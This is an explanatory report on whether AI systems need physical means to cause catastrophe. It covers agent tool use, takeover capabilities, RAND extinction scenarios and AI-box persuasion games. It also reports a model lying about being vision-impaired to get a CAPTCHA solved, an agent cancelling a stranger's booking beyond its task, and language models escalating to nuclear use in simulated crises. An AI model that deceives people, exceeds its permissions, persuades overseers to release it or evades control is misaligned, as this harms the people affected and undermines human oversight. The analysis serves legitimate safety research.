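# Can current AI systems cause a catastrophe without being given robots, weapons or other physical means?

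## The question and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it cannot open a valve, post a letter or pull a trigger. Researchers and legislators nevertheless worry that systems built on such models could help to kill people in very large numbers. A common reply is that a language model only produces text, so it can cause a catastrophe only if humans first give it tools, physical devices or autonomy, meaning freedom to act without a person's approval at each step. This report calls that claim the access premise.

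Whether an AI system needs access to cause a catastrophe depends heavily on what counts as access. If the word covers every channel through which a system's output can affect the world, including the people who read it, the premise that access is necessary is true but nearly trivial. A program whose output reaches nobody and nothing is harmless, and every chatbot in use already has access. If the word covers only robots, weapons and machinery, the premise is a substantive claim, and one workable route from text to mass death through a human reader would refute it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the wide sense, counting "a human who acts on its output" as a channel of influence alongside software tools and office workflows. The wide sense is better for tracing harm because anyone who thinks a system is safe must then name the channels that are closed.

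"Given" is also ambiguous. A company may grant a system access on purpose or leave access open by mistake, and a system may also exploit a vulnerability that nobody knew about. A premise about what humans first give a system fits this last case poorly, though it fits deliberate grants well.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and connect to any tool, are some months behind. Companies sell most of these systems as agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools and take many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. In *AI explained*, written for UN News, Dickinson (2026) notes that a few years ago AI could answer questions or generate text, and that today it increasingly acts with little human supervision.

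### How text becomes action

The mechanism that turns a text generator into an agent is simple enough to set out in full. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, uses a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The programmer's application sends the model the user's question, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs it needs.
2. The model writes a tool call instead of an answer. This is text in a fixed format, here a request for the weather tool with "Paris" filled in.
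3. The application recognises the format and runs the lookup.
4. The application sends the model the question, the tool description, the tool call and the result, which is 25 degrees.
5. The model writes a sentence for the user, or else writes another tool call, and the cycle starts again.

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." This is accurate, and a defender of the access premise can fairly cite it, but how reassuring it is depends on the software that handles the model's requests. In practice, writing a command amounts to executing it if the software carries out every well-formed request, but not if the software stops to show each request to a person.

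Tools also differ in where they run. Anthropic's command-line tool runs inside the customer's application, while its web search tool runs on Anthropic's servers. So either the customer or the AI developer may be best placed to block a dangerous request, depending on the tool.

An agent is an AI system that runs in a loop, which Sienicki and Sienicki describe as assessing, acting, observing and reassessing. They caution that permission to keep acting doesn't guarantee competence and that errors can accumulate as the loop repeats, which is a reason for less alarm. They also conclude that an assessment often has to cover the whole deployed system, including the software that runs the loop, any stored memory, the tools, the passwords and the surroundings. The same model can be used in a homework helper and in a program that manages a company's servers, so the question of whether "the model" is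 dangerous has no good answer unless the system is specified.

### A ladder of access

Access comes in degrees. The rungs below run from the least direct to the most direct.

1. Text read by one person. A patient asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and swallows the dose it names.
2. Text read by millions. Every copy of the model has the same flaw, so the same wrong dose goes out to everyone who asks.
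3. Web search. A travel assistant writes a query and a search engine returns pages. Information flows mostly inwards, though the query itself carries whatever the model put in it to an outside machine.
4. Running code. A programming assistant types commands at a computer's command line. A single tool now stands in for thousands, because the assistant can start any program that its account on that machine is allowed to use.
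5. Passwords and money. With a login or a payment card, a system can act in a person's name. In a case from Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked an agent to move him up a gym's waitlist. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it threw a stranger off the list.
6. Physical equipment. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless taxis, which must avoid accidents in a split second, with no time to consult a human. A taxi's driving system is not a chatbot, but it does show that people will hand moving machinery to software for ordinary commercial reasons.
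7. Weapons. An armed drone carries software that picks a target and fires, and no person confirms the shot.

The ladder ranks systems by how little human action remains between output and effect, not by how much harm they can do. A model with only one reader may cause great harm if that reader commands an army. Giving a model a command line may add little risk if it runs in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside it.

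Two systems on the same rung can also differ in what they are allowed to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore distinguish a system's deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (its authorisations to use them). For example, a connection to a hospital database is an affordance, while permissions determine whether the system may alter the records or only read them. A system that may alter them could change somebody's prescription by mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scheme and contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing. Unlike the chatbot, the second system has opportunities to start up new machines or copy a model's files elsewhere.

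Autonomy is a separate dimension again. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grade it from 0 to 4:

- At 0 a system only responds to prompts.
- At 1 it uses tools under human confirmation.
- At 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints.
- At 3 it works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions.
- At 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment.

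The top grade complicates the access premise, because a system that can acquire resources can gain more access without anyone granting it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) draws the line near that grade, at systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It argues that complete freedom to create and execute code could let a system override human control even when it is nominally constrained.

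### What counts as a catastrophe

People sometimes disagree about whether current AI could cause a catastrophe because they differ on how many deaths the word implies. Three very different thresholds are in common use.

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI developers, sets the lowest bar. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out,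 with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Legislators chose the figure of 50. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

A second threshold is global catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes it as widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Five million deaths would be 100,000 times the Californian threshold.

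The last is human extinction, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. A disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. They distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence over the future, either of which could leave people alive.

A few invented events show how the thresholds come apart. Assume in each that the AI is a frontier model in the Californian sense.

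| Event | SB 53 | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent's cyberattack destroys $2 billion of property and kills nobody | Yes | No | No |
| A group releases a pathogen made with a model's expert help, and five million people die | Yes | Yes | No |
| A government follows a chatbot's bad advice into a conventional war, and five million people die | No | Yes | No |
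| A system that has escaped its developer's control brings about the death of every human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The war kills 100,000 times as many people as the legal definition requires, but on a plain reading it falls outside that definition because the chatbot did not help with one of the listed weapons, commit a crime without supervision, or escape anyone's control. The legal threshold therefore differs from the others in more than its lower death toll.

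Expert help with a weapon, such as a pathogen, can consist entirely of text. By covering such help, California law already recognizes a route to catastrophe that requires no tools and no machines under the model's control. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose AI models that includes frontier models), so a model that only repeats the contents of a library book does not count.

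Showing that AI could cause human extinction requires a much stronger argument than showing that it could reach either of the other thresholds, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a process able to wreck global institutions would need another mechanism to kill all the survivors. A persuasive case that current systems could cross the Californian threshold is therefore very weak evidence that they could cause extinction.

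### Misuse, accident and goals of a system's own

Harm on any of these scales can begin in different ways, and access plays a different part in each.

In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses an AI system to bring it about. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it. The person supplies the goal and often the physical means, so a model with no tools can still contribute to a plan that someone carries out in a laboratory or a bank.

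An accident can happen without ill will from anyone. Chin distinguishes risks in which a model fails at something people want from risks in which it succeeds at something they do not want, and the clearest accidents are of the first kind. How much harm such a failure does depends mostly on whether a person checks the system's output before it takes effect. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is a nuisance if a nurse checks the draft, but it may kill the patient if the dose goes straight to an infusion pump. Stix and colleagues expect such "pure malfunctions" to remain possible even if researchers found a way to give AI systems exactly the goals their developers intend.

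The third case is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A system can have "goals of its own" in this sense without being conscious or malicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had become competent at the wrong task. Real episodes can be harder to classify. The agent at the gym pursued the goal its user had set, but by a means the user had not asked for, so one could reasonably call the episode either an accident or misalignment.

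Misalignment is also different from loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that good enough safety measures might still control a misaligned system. They also separate active loss of control, in which a system works against oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate so many decisions, and such complex ones, that they can no longer practically supervise the system. The passive kind involves no escape, because people give the system all of its access.

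For the active kind, researchers commonly name three conditions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists them in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". He adds that all three were present in a real system that summer. Each condition can be missing while the others are present. A system with a misaligned goal will fail if it lacks the capability to pursue it, and even a capable system can do little if its environment gives it nothing it can use.

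The access premise holds that although a system might have a bad goal and great skill, humans still decide whether its environment is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states the condition slightly differently, saying that people must put a system in a setting where it already has the access it needs to do harm, or "can gain" it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a system can gain access it wasn't given. Whoever sets up a system can determine in advance what access it will have only if it can't get more from the people it talks to or the networks it can reach.

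## The argument that a language model must first be given physical means

The access premise is the core of a longer argument, which is easier to judge one step at a time.

1. A catastrophe needs physical effects.
2. A language model outputs only text.
3. Text has physical effects only through something that humans supply.
4. Humans can decline to supply it.
5. So the risk lies in human choices and not in the model.

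Premise 1 is close to true. Under California's SB 53, a billion-dollar theft might qualify as catastrophic without any physical damage, but mass death is physical by any definition. Premise 2 is also sound, since even an agent only writes requests that other software carries out. The dispute is about premises 3 and 4, and about whether the conclusion follows from them.

### A chatbot that only talks

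The economics writer Noah Smith made this argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He lists ways humanity could die out fairly quickly: nuclear war, bioweapons, other weapons of mass destruction, mass suicide, extermination by robots and environmental catastrophe. He then looks for a way a chatbot could cause any of them, and finds no plausible one.

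Smith argues that a chatbot could start a nuclear war only if the person with the launch codes asked it whether to fire and then obeyed the answer. He thinks that any AI in control of warheads would almost certainly be a numerical algorithm with no use for text. He says that robots don't act by reading and interpreting text either, so a language model can give instructions to a human but not to a robot. If a model explains how to build a weapon, he argues, it has taken the method from published material that a determined reader could have found with a search engine. He also writes that models cannot get into a bank's systems "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do".

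Companies have since built and trained models to do that. The chatbots Smith described ran only when a person typed something, whereas an agent keeps working without further input. His point about robots is also outdated, because software can turn a line of text in a fixed format into a motor command as easily as into a weather lookup.

Even writers who doubt the grander claims about AI accept that agents have become more independent. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who examined the announcement with three colleagues, point out in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google released neither the code nor the logs. They still count the experiment as further evidence that agents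 can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

Smith's reply about persuasion has held up better. He grants that a model might talk people into war or terrorism, but points out that cults, despots and online trolls already do. If one persuasive voice can set off a weapons system, he argues, that will happen sooner or later even without AI. His remedy is to make command systems robust against human folly, whatever its source.

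This is good advice, but it matters whether success comes sooner or later, and that depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt to talk someone into causing a disaster has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 0.1% after a thousand attempts and about 63% after a million. Software that talks to millions of people could make far more attempts than any cult.

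Smith also replies that a rogue model's first bad suggestion would probably be something smaller, such as betting all your money on one company's shares, and that organisations would hear of it and be on their guard. In that case attempts are not independent, because each failure would make later attempts less likely to succeed. His answer depends on somebody noticing the failures and recognising what they have in common.

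Smith's earlier essay was about chatbots and the end of humanity, and he allowed that a more general AI might kill everyone. By December 2025, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) wrote that what a godlike superintelligence would do seems, at first blush, "utterly unknowable". This is compatible with the earlier essay but much less reassuring.

### Capability without power

Kapoor and Narayanan give the best defence of premise 4. In their essay, they distinguish a system's capability, roughly what it can do in a test, from its power, which is how far it can change the world around it. For example, a chess program can beat every human player without being able to affect anything outside the game.

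The distinction matters because many people who fear superintelligence expect systems to gain power almost automatically as they become more capable. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, identifies this as the central disagreement. If capability does bring power, safety depends on keeping control of very capable systems; otherwise, it depends mainly on the institutions, incentives and rules that determine how much power those systems get.

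Kapoor and Narayanan think a system must perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its makers would then shut it down and redesign it, so a system that followed instructions this literally would never be allowed to run a factory.

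Kapoor and Narayanan also give a reason to conclude that the risk lies in human choices. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a company password can split the job into innocent-looking tasks: scan social media profiles, pick a target, write a persuasive email. The request to write the email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harmful plan exists only in the criminal's code. They therefore rely on later defences, such as email filters, and doubt that anyone can build a model that is impossible to misuse.

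The argument from earned access works well for hospitals and banks, which tend to adopt technology slowly and answer to regulators. It works less well for people whom nobody oversees. In another post from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt a technology. If one company declines to connect its model to something dangerous, a stranger can still connect a downloaded one, so humanity as a whole may be unable to decline even though each person can.

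Good behaviour in small tasks is evidence about large ones only if the system behaves the same way in both. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to help detect deception. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements then resolved the question. It is uncertain whether research on deception will be as conclusive, and companies are giving AI systems access in the meantime.

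### What a takeover would take

Models might also be safe because they lack the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, tests this possibility by comparing the abilities AI would probably need to take over the world with those of models at the time. In a takeover, the AI's actions mainly determine what happens to everyone, and humans can no longer shut it down.

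Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, draws seven characteristics from earlier theoretical work but warns that they may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

| Characteristic | What the AI can do or wants | Baum's verdict on models up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Intelligence amplification | Raise its own abilities, for example by rewriting its code | Works in narrow areas, far short of what a takeover needs |
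| C2 Strategizing | Plan for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor even at basic tasks |
| C3 Social manipulation | Get people to help, knowingly or not | Some ability, including deception |
| C4 Hacking | Exploit security flaws for its own ends | Useful to human hackers, not able to act alone |
| C5 Technology research | Invent technology that gives it power over humans | Helps human scientists, but makes things up |
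| C6 Economic productivity | Earn money or automate the economy | A limited contribution at most |
| C7 Dangerous goals | Pursue ends that would lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

A simple formula ties these together:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

Here R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and P_K is the probability that a catastrophe follows if it is able. With invented values of 1% for P_T and 10% for P_K, R would be 0.1%. Baum gives no numbers but judges P_T to be low, "perhaps very low". He does not put it at zero, because testers may have missed some abilities, nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires, and a model might hide what it can do.

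The seven characteristics do not include having robots or weapons. Baum mentions robotics as one way an AI might take control, along with hacking into infrastructure and manipulating people over the internet. On this analysis, a system with enough skill could obtain physical means itself. Baum's reassurance therefore depends on AI lacking that skill, and does not support the premise that AI must first be given physical means.

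AI systems have also become far better at planning. Baum had found their shortfall in this skill so severe that it was the most reassuring one about takeover. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order, it produced "Survive to both need we". A model with that weakness could hardly outwit a government. The agents of 2026 can keep long projects going without getting stuck, so Baum's verdict on strategizing no longer describes the best systems.

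A more recent report supports Baum's overall conclusion. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and "gaining access to real-world systems". Access is thus listed as something an AI might become good at getting. Axios adds that recent agents have nevertheless acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear.

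Baum also describes a slower takeover in which people hand more and more of the economy to AI because it works well, until they can no longer remove it without great suffering, and then they lose oversight of it. Humans supply all the access in this scenario, and no system seizes anything. Premise 4 is true of each step, since somebody could have declined, but the catastrophe still happens.

### How an AI could kill everyone

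*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND in May 2025, examines the most demanding threshold for a catastrophe, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation if anyone survived.

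They began with nuclear war and supposed that an AI could launch every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 across nine countries. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive.

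Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be reaching the communities that isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, and could not rule it out.

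The last scenario was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate to do harm. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that humanity makes in a year, would leave nowhere for people to live, whereas with extra carbon dioxide people could still move as far as the poles. According to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report calls this scenario "a true extinction threat" and says it could falsify the team's hypothesis. The report also concedes that AI's role in it is unclear.

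In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles;
- the ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it.

The attempt would fail if any of the four capabilities were missing. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely hard to carry out. Vermeer's article in Scientific American therefore concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to achieve but not impossible. It adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

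The RAND team does not assume that somebody has to grant an AI control of physical systems, although the second item on the list looks like the access premise. The report considers three ways in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately make AI part of the chain of decision. An AI could deceive officials with political messages or false technical data. Or it could take control without authorisation, most likely through computer networks. A human knowingly hands over access only in the first case. For pathogens, the report says that an AI would need either capable robots or "the assistance of humans".

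It could be very hard to kill everyone but much easier to kill millions, and RAND's study was not designed to measure how hard the lesser disaster would be. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would not meet the study's threshold, although it would kill more than a thousand times as many people as the "several million" that Chin gives as an example of a global catastrophe.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objects that the team measured the wrong thing. It argues that an AI that wanted power would not need to kill everybody to take control, because conquerors seldom do. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and at any pace. It could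 also steal money and hire people, so it would not have to wait for better robots.

The Rotterdam comparison supports the claim that relatively few deaths can be enough to make a country give in, but it is much weaker evidence that software could make one do so. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and had bombers overhead, which is the kind of physical force in dispute. The argument that an AI system could hire people is a more serious reply to RAND, because those people could act physically for a system that has no machinery.

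### Whether a guard can keep saying no

Premise 4 assumes that people who can refuse will keep refusing, even when a clever system tries to persuade them. Researchers debated this long before chatbots were capable enough to cause concern. Some proposed keeping an advanced AI "in a box", on a computer connected to the world only by a text screen, so that it could get out only if its human gatekeeper released it. The proposal assumes that a gatekeeper who has already decided to refuse can keep refusing.

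Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, doubted it. The Manitoban's *The Singularity* (2014) recounts that he proposed a game in 2002 to test the point. One player acts as the AI and the other as a gatekeeper, and they communicate only by text chat. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to let the AI out, and the gatekeeper wins by refusing until time runs out, typically after two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI, and a computer science student named Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper.

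Yudkowsky won his first two games. He and another player, Justin Corwin, later won on "many - but not all" occasions, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*. A later player known as Tuxedage reported two more victories. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage also considered the original rules inadequate and wrote a revised set.

In these games, text alone has sometimes persuaded a person whose whole task was to refuse. The games may understate the danger. The reference page *AI-box experiment* points out that two hours is a short time to win over a determined opponent, while a real AI would have much longer and would need to succeed only once.

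The games are weak evidence about real guards, though. No AI took part, the players were volunteers, and there were few games. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so outsiders can't check what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost. His official page recorded the two early wins and left out the later losses. Some tactics could work only in a game. For instance, the AI player can argue that a win would draw public attention to AI safety, which gives the gatekeeper a good reason to lose on purpose. A guard at a real laboratory wouldn't have that reason and would know that the consequences were real.

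A gatekeeper who lets the AI out of the box also does so knowingly. So even if the AI won every time, that would not disprove the claim that a human has to grant access. It would only make the claim no longer reassuring, because we could not rely on the human to refuse.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a related idea, an "oracle", which is an AI that only answers questions. Baum notes that language models later adopted this question-and-answer format, and cites the 2012 paper among several that suggest such systems are likely to have dangerous goals unless their designers take care. Even without physical means, an oracle poses some risk by giving people text, because people ask it questions in order to act on the answers, and an oracle whose answers never affected anything would be safe but useless.

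### The weak version and the strong version

The argument fails because "something that humans supply" means different things in premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is true only if the phrase includes a reader who can act physically, while premise 4 is plausible only if it means equipment such as robots and weapons. A hospital can refuse to connect a chatbot to its infusion pumps, but a company can't sell a chatbot without supplying it with readers.

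The access premise has two versions, one for the wide sense of "access" and one for the narrow sense. The weak version, that a model needs some channel to the world before it can do harm, is true but settles very little.

The strong version of this argument is that a model can cause a catastrophe only if somebody knowingly grants it a physical means of acting. If this were true, governments could keep a register of such grants and largely ignore everything else.

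Even the strong version would not show that the risk lies in human choices "and not in the model". Suppose two hospitals let different models change prescriptions, and one model makes a hundred times as many errors as the other. The hospitals have made the same choice about access but face very different risks. The danger depends on both the access and the model's behaviour, so controlling either one can reduce it.

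Three points decide whether the strong version survives.

One question is whether people can serve as the channel through which a model acts on the physical world. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023 and Baum retells, a language model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It asked a human worker to solve the puzzle, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with impaired vision. The worker did so without knowing what the solution was for. The harm was trivial, so the case shows that a model can act through people but not how much harm it could do that way. It would refute the strong version of the argument only if it showed that people could do enough on a model's behalf to cause a catastrophe.

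An AI system may need only a network connection to cause physical harm, because computers already control a great deal of machinery. RAND's nuclear scenario of unauthorised control works this way. Whether current systems could cause a catastrophe like this depends largely on how well they can break into those computers and how much harm the connected machines can do.

People might also give an AI access without knowing it. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The buyer of such a robot would have supplied the physical means before the dangerous software was installed, and would never have faced the decision that premise 4 describes.

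## People who act on what a model says

A military officer who reads a chatbot's answers may be able to order a missile fired. If those answers can lead the officer into a disaster, the strong version of the access premise is false, because the chatbot didn't need to control the weapons itself. Members of the public and hired workers can also act on a model's output. Each has far less power than a commander, but there are many more of them, and most work without anyone reviewing what they do.

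### A false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest case so far comes from the US military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

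The claim came from a chatbot that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that the chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, before it misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

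Commanders treated the report as accurate and began to prepare an interception. CNN's article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), cites two sources who said that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship. One of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. They called the operation off, and the ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

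One retelling, The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, credits an analyst with discovering the error. CNN says the analyst wrote the report and other officials caught the error, so the successful check came late and from people who had not used the chatbot.

The account rests on four people CNN does not name. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, also did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three senior Democratic senators then asked for inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released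 does not independently establish what happened.

If CNN's sources are right, the chatbot could read classified data but had no control over any ship or aircraft. The people who readied the boarding party had apparently never decided to trust a chatbot, because the report looked like any other. The ship case suggests a less dramatic way for a chatbot to cause harm than Smith's example of a person with launch codes who obeys one. An analyst several levels below anyone who gives orders can pass on a chatbot's false answer, and by the time it reaches the top, nobody can tell that a chatbot wrote it.

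One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and a boarding is far less serious than mass death. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, but the two governments settled the matter without fighting. A boarding during another war might have gone worse, and both countries have nuclear weapons, but people would have had to choose every further step.

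The chatbot had no goal of its own and did not plan, deceive or hack, so it used none of the abilities that Baum lists as necessary for a takeover. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender see the case as support for their argument that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and overlook unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. The headline overstates the evidence, but their point about unreliability stands, because a simple factual error had more effect on the US military than any rogue system is known to have had.

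### Why readers miss the error

Automation bias is the habit of accepting automated advice without checking it enough. The usual remedy is to remind users that the machine can be wrong. A reminder might have helped the analyst, but it could not have helped commanders who did not know a machine was involved. A rule requiring labels on AI-assisted passages would have given them a reason to ask questions sooner.

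CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. According to The Maritime Executive, they also warned that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Schuler adds that organisations use different systems and safety procedures. Under its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models.

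More use means more missed errors, even with good reviewers. In an invented example, analysts file 10,000 AI-assisted reports a year, 1% contain a serious mistake, and reviewers catch 95% of those mistakes, so five bad reports get through. With 100,000 reports, 50 get through, assuming the extra work doesn't make reviewers rush. A case in which reviewers caught a mistake therefore gives only limited reassurance that serious mistakes won't get through elsewhere.

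The senators' letter mentions a second incident, in which force was used. It cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS treats this as unestablished too. It would also be a different kind of failure, since outdated data can mislead an officer using a paper map. An investigator would have to find out whether the AI made anyone less likely to check how old the data was.

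Commanders can also get exactly what they want from a model. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor who had used its Claude models to collect information about US naval forces. Claude helped to build software that identified and tracked naval positions from public sources, and the resulting files included the transponder identifiers of ships and aircraft. Schuler does not report any attack that used this material. Still, a navy's enemies may already have missiles and lack only a good list of where to aim them. Here the text would supply the missing part of an attack, and the human reader would supply the weapon. (Weapons that fire without a human decision are another matter, since nobody has to read anything.)

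### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The analyst in the ship case asked a chatbot for facts, but an officer might ask one what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London studied how models choose in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

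Every turn had the same steps:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately. The two did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The descriptions of the options included no numbers to rank them. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose choice was replaced was told that it was an accident.

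The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in all but one of the games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
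|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule raised its already extreme choices to the maximum. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever picked one, even when losing badly. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

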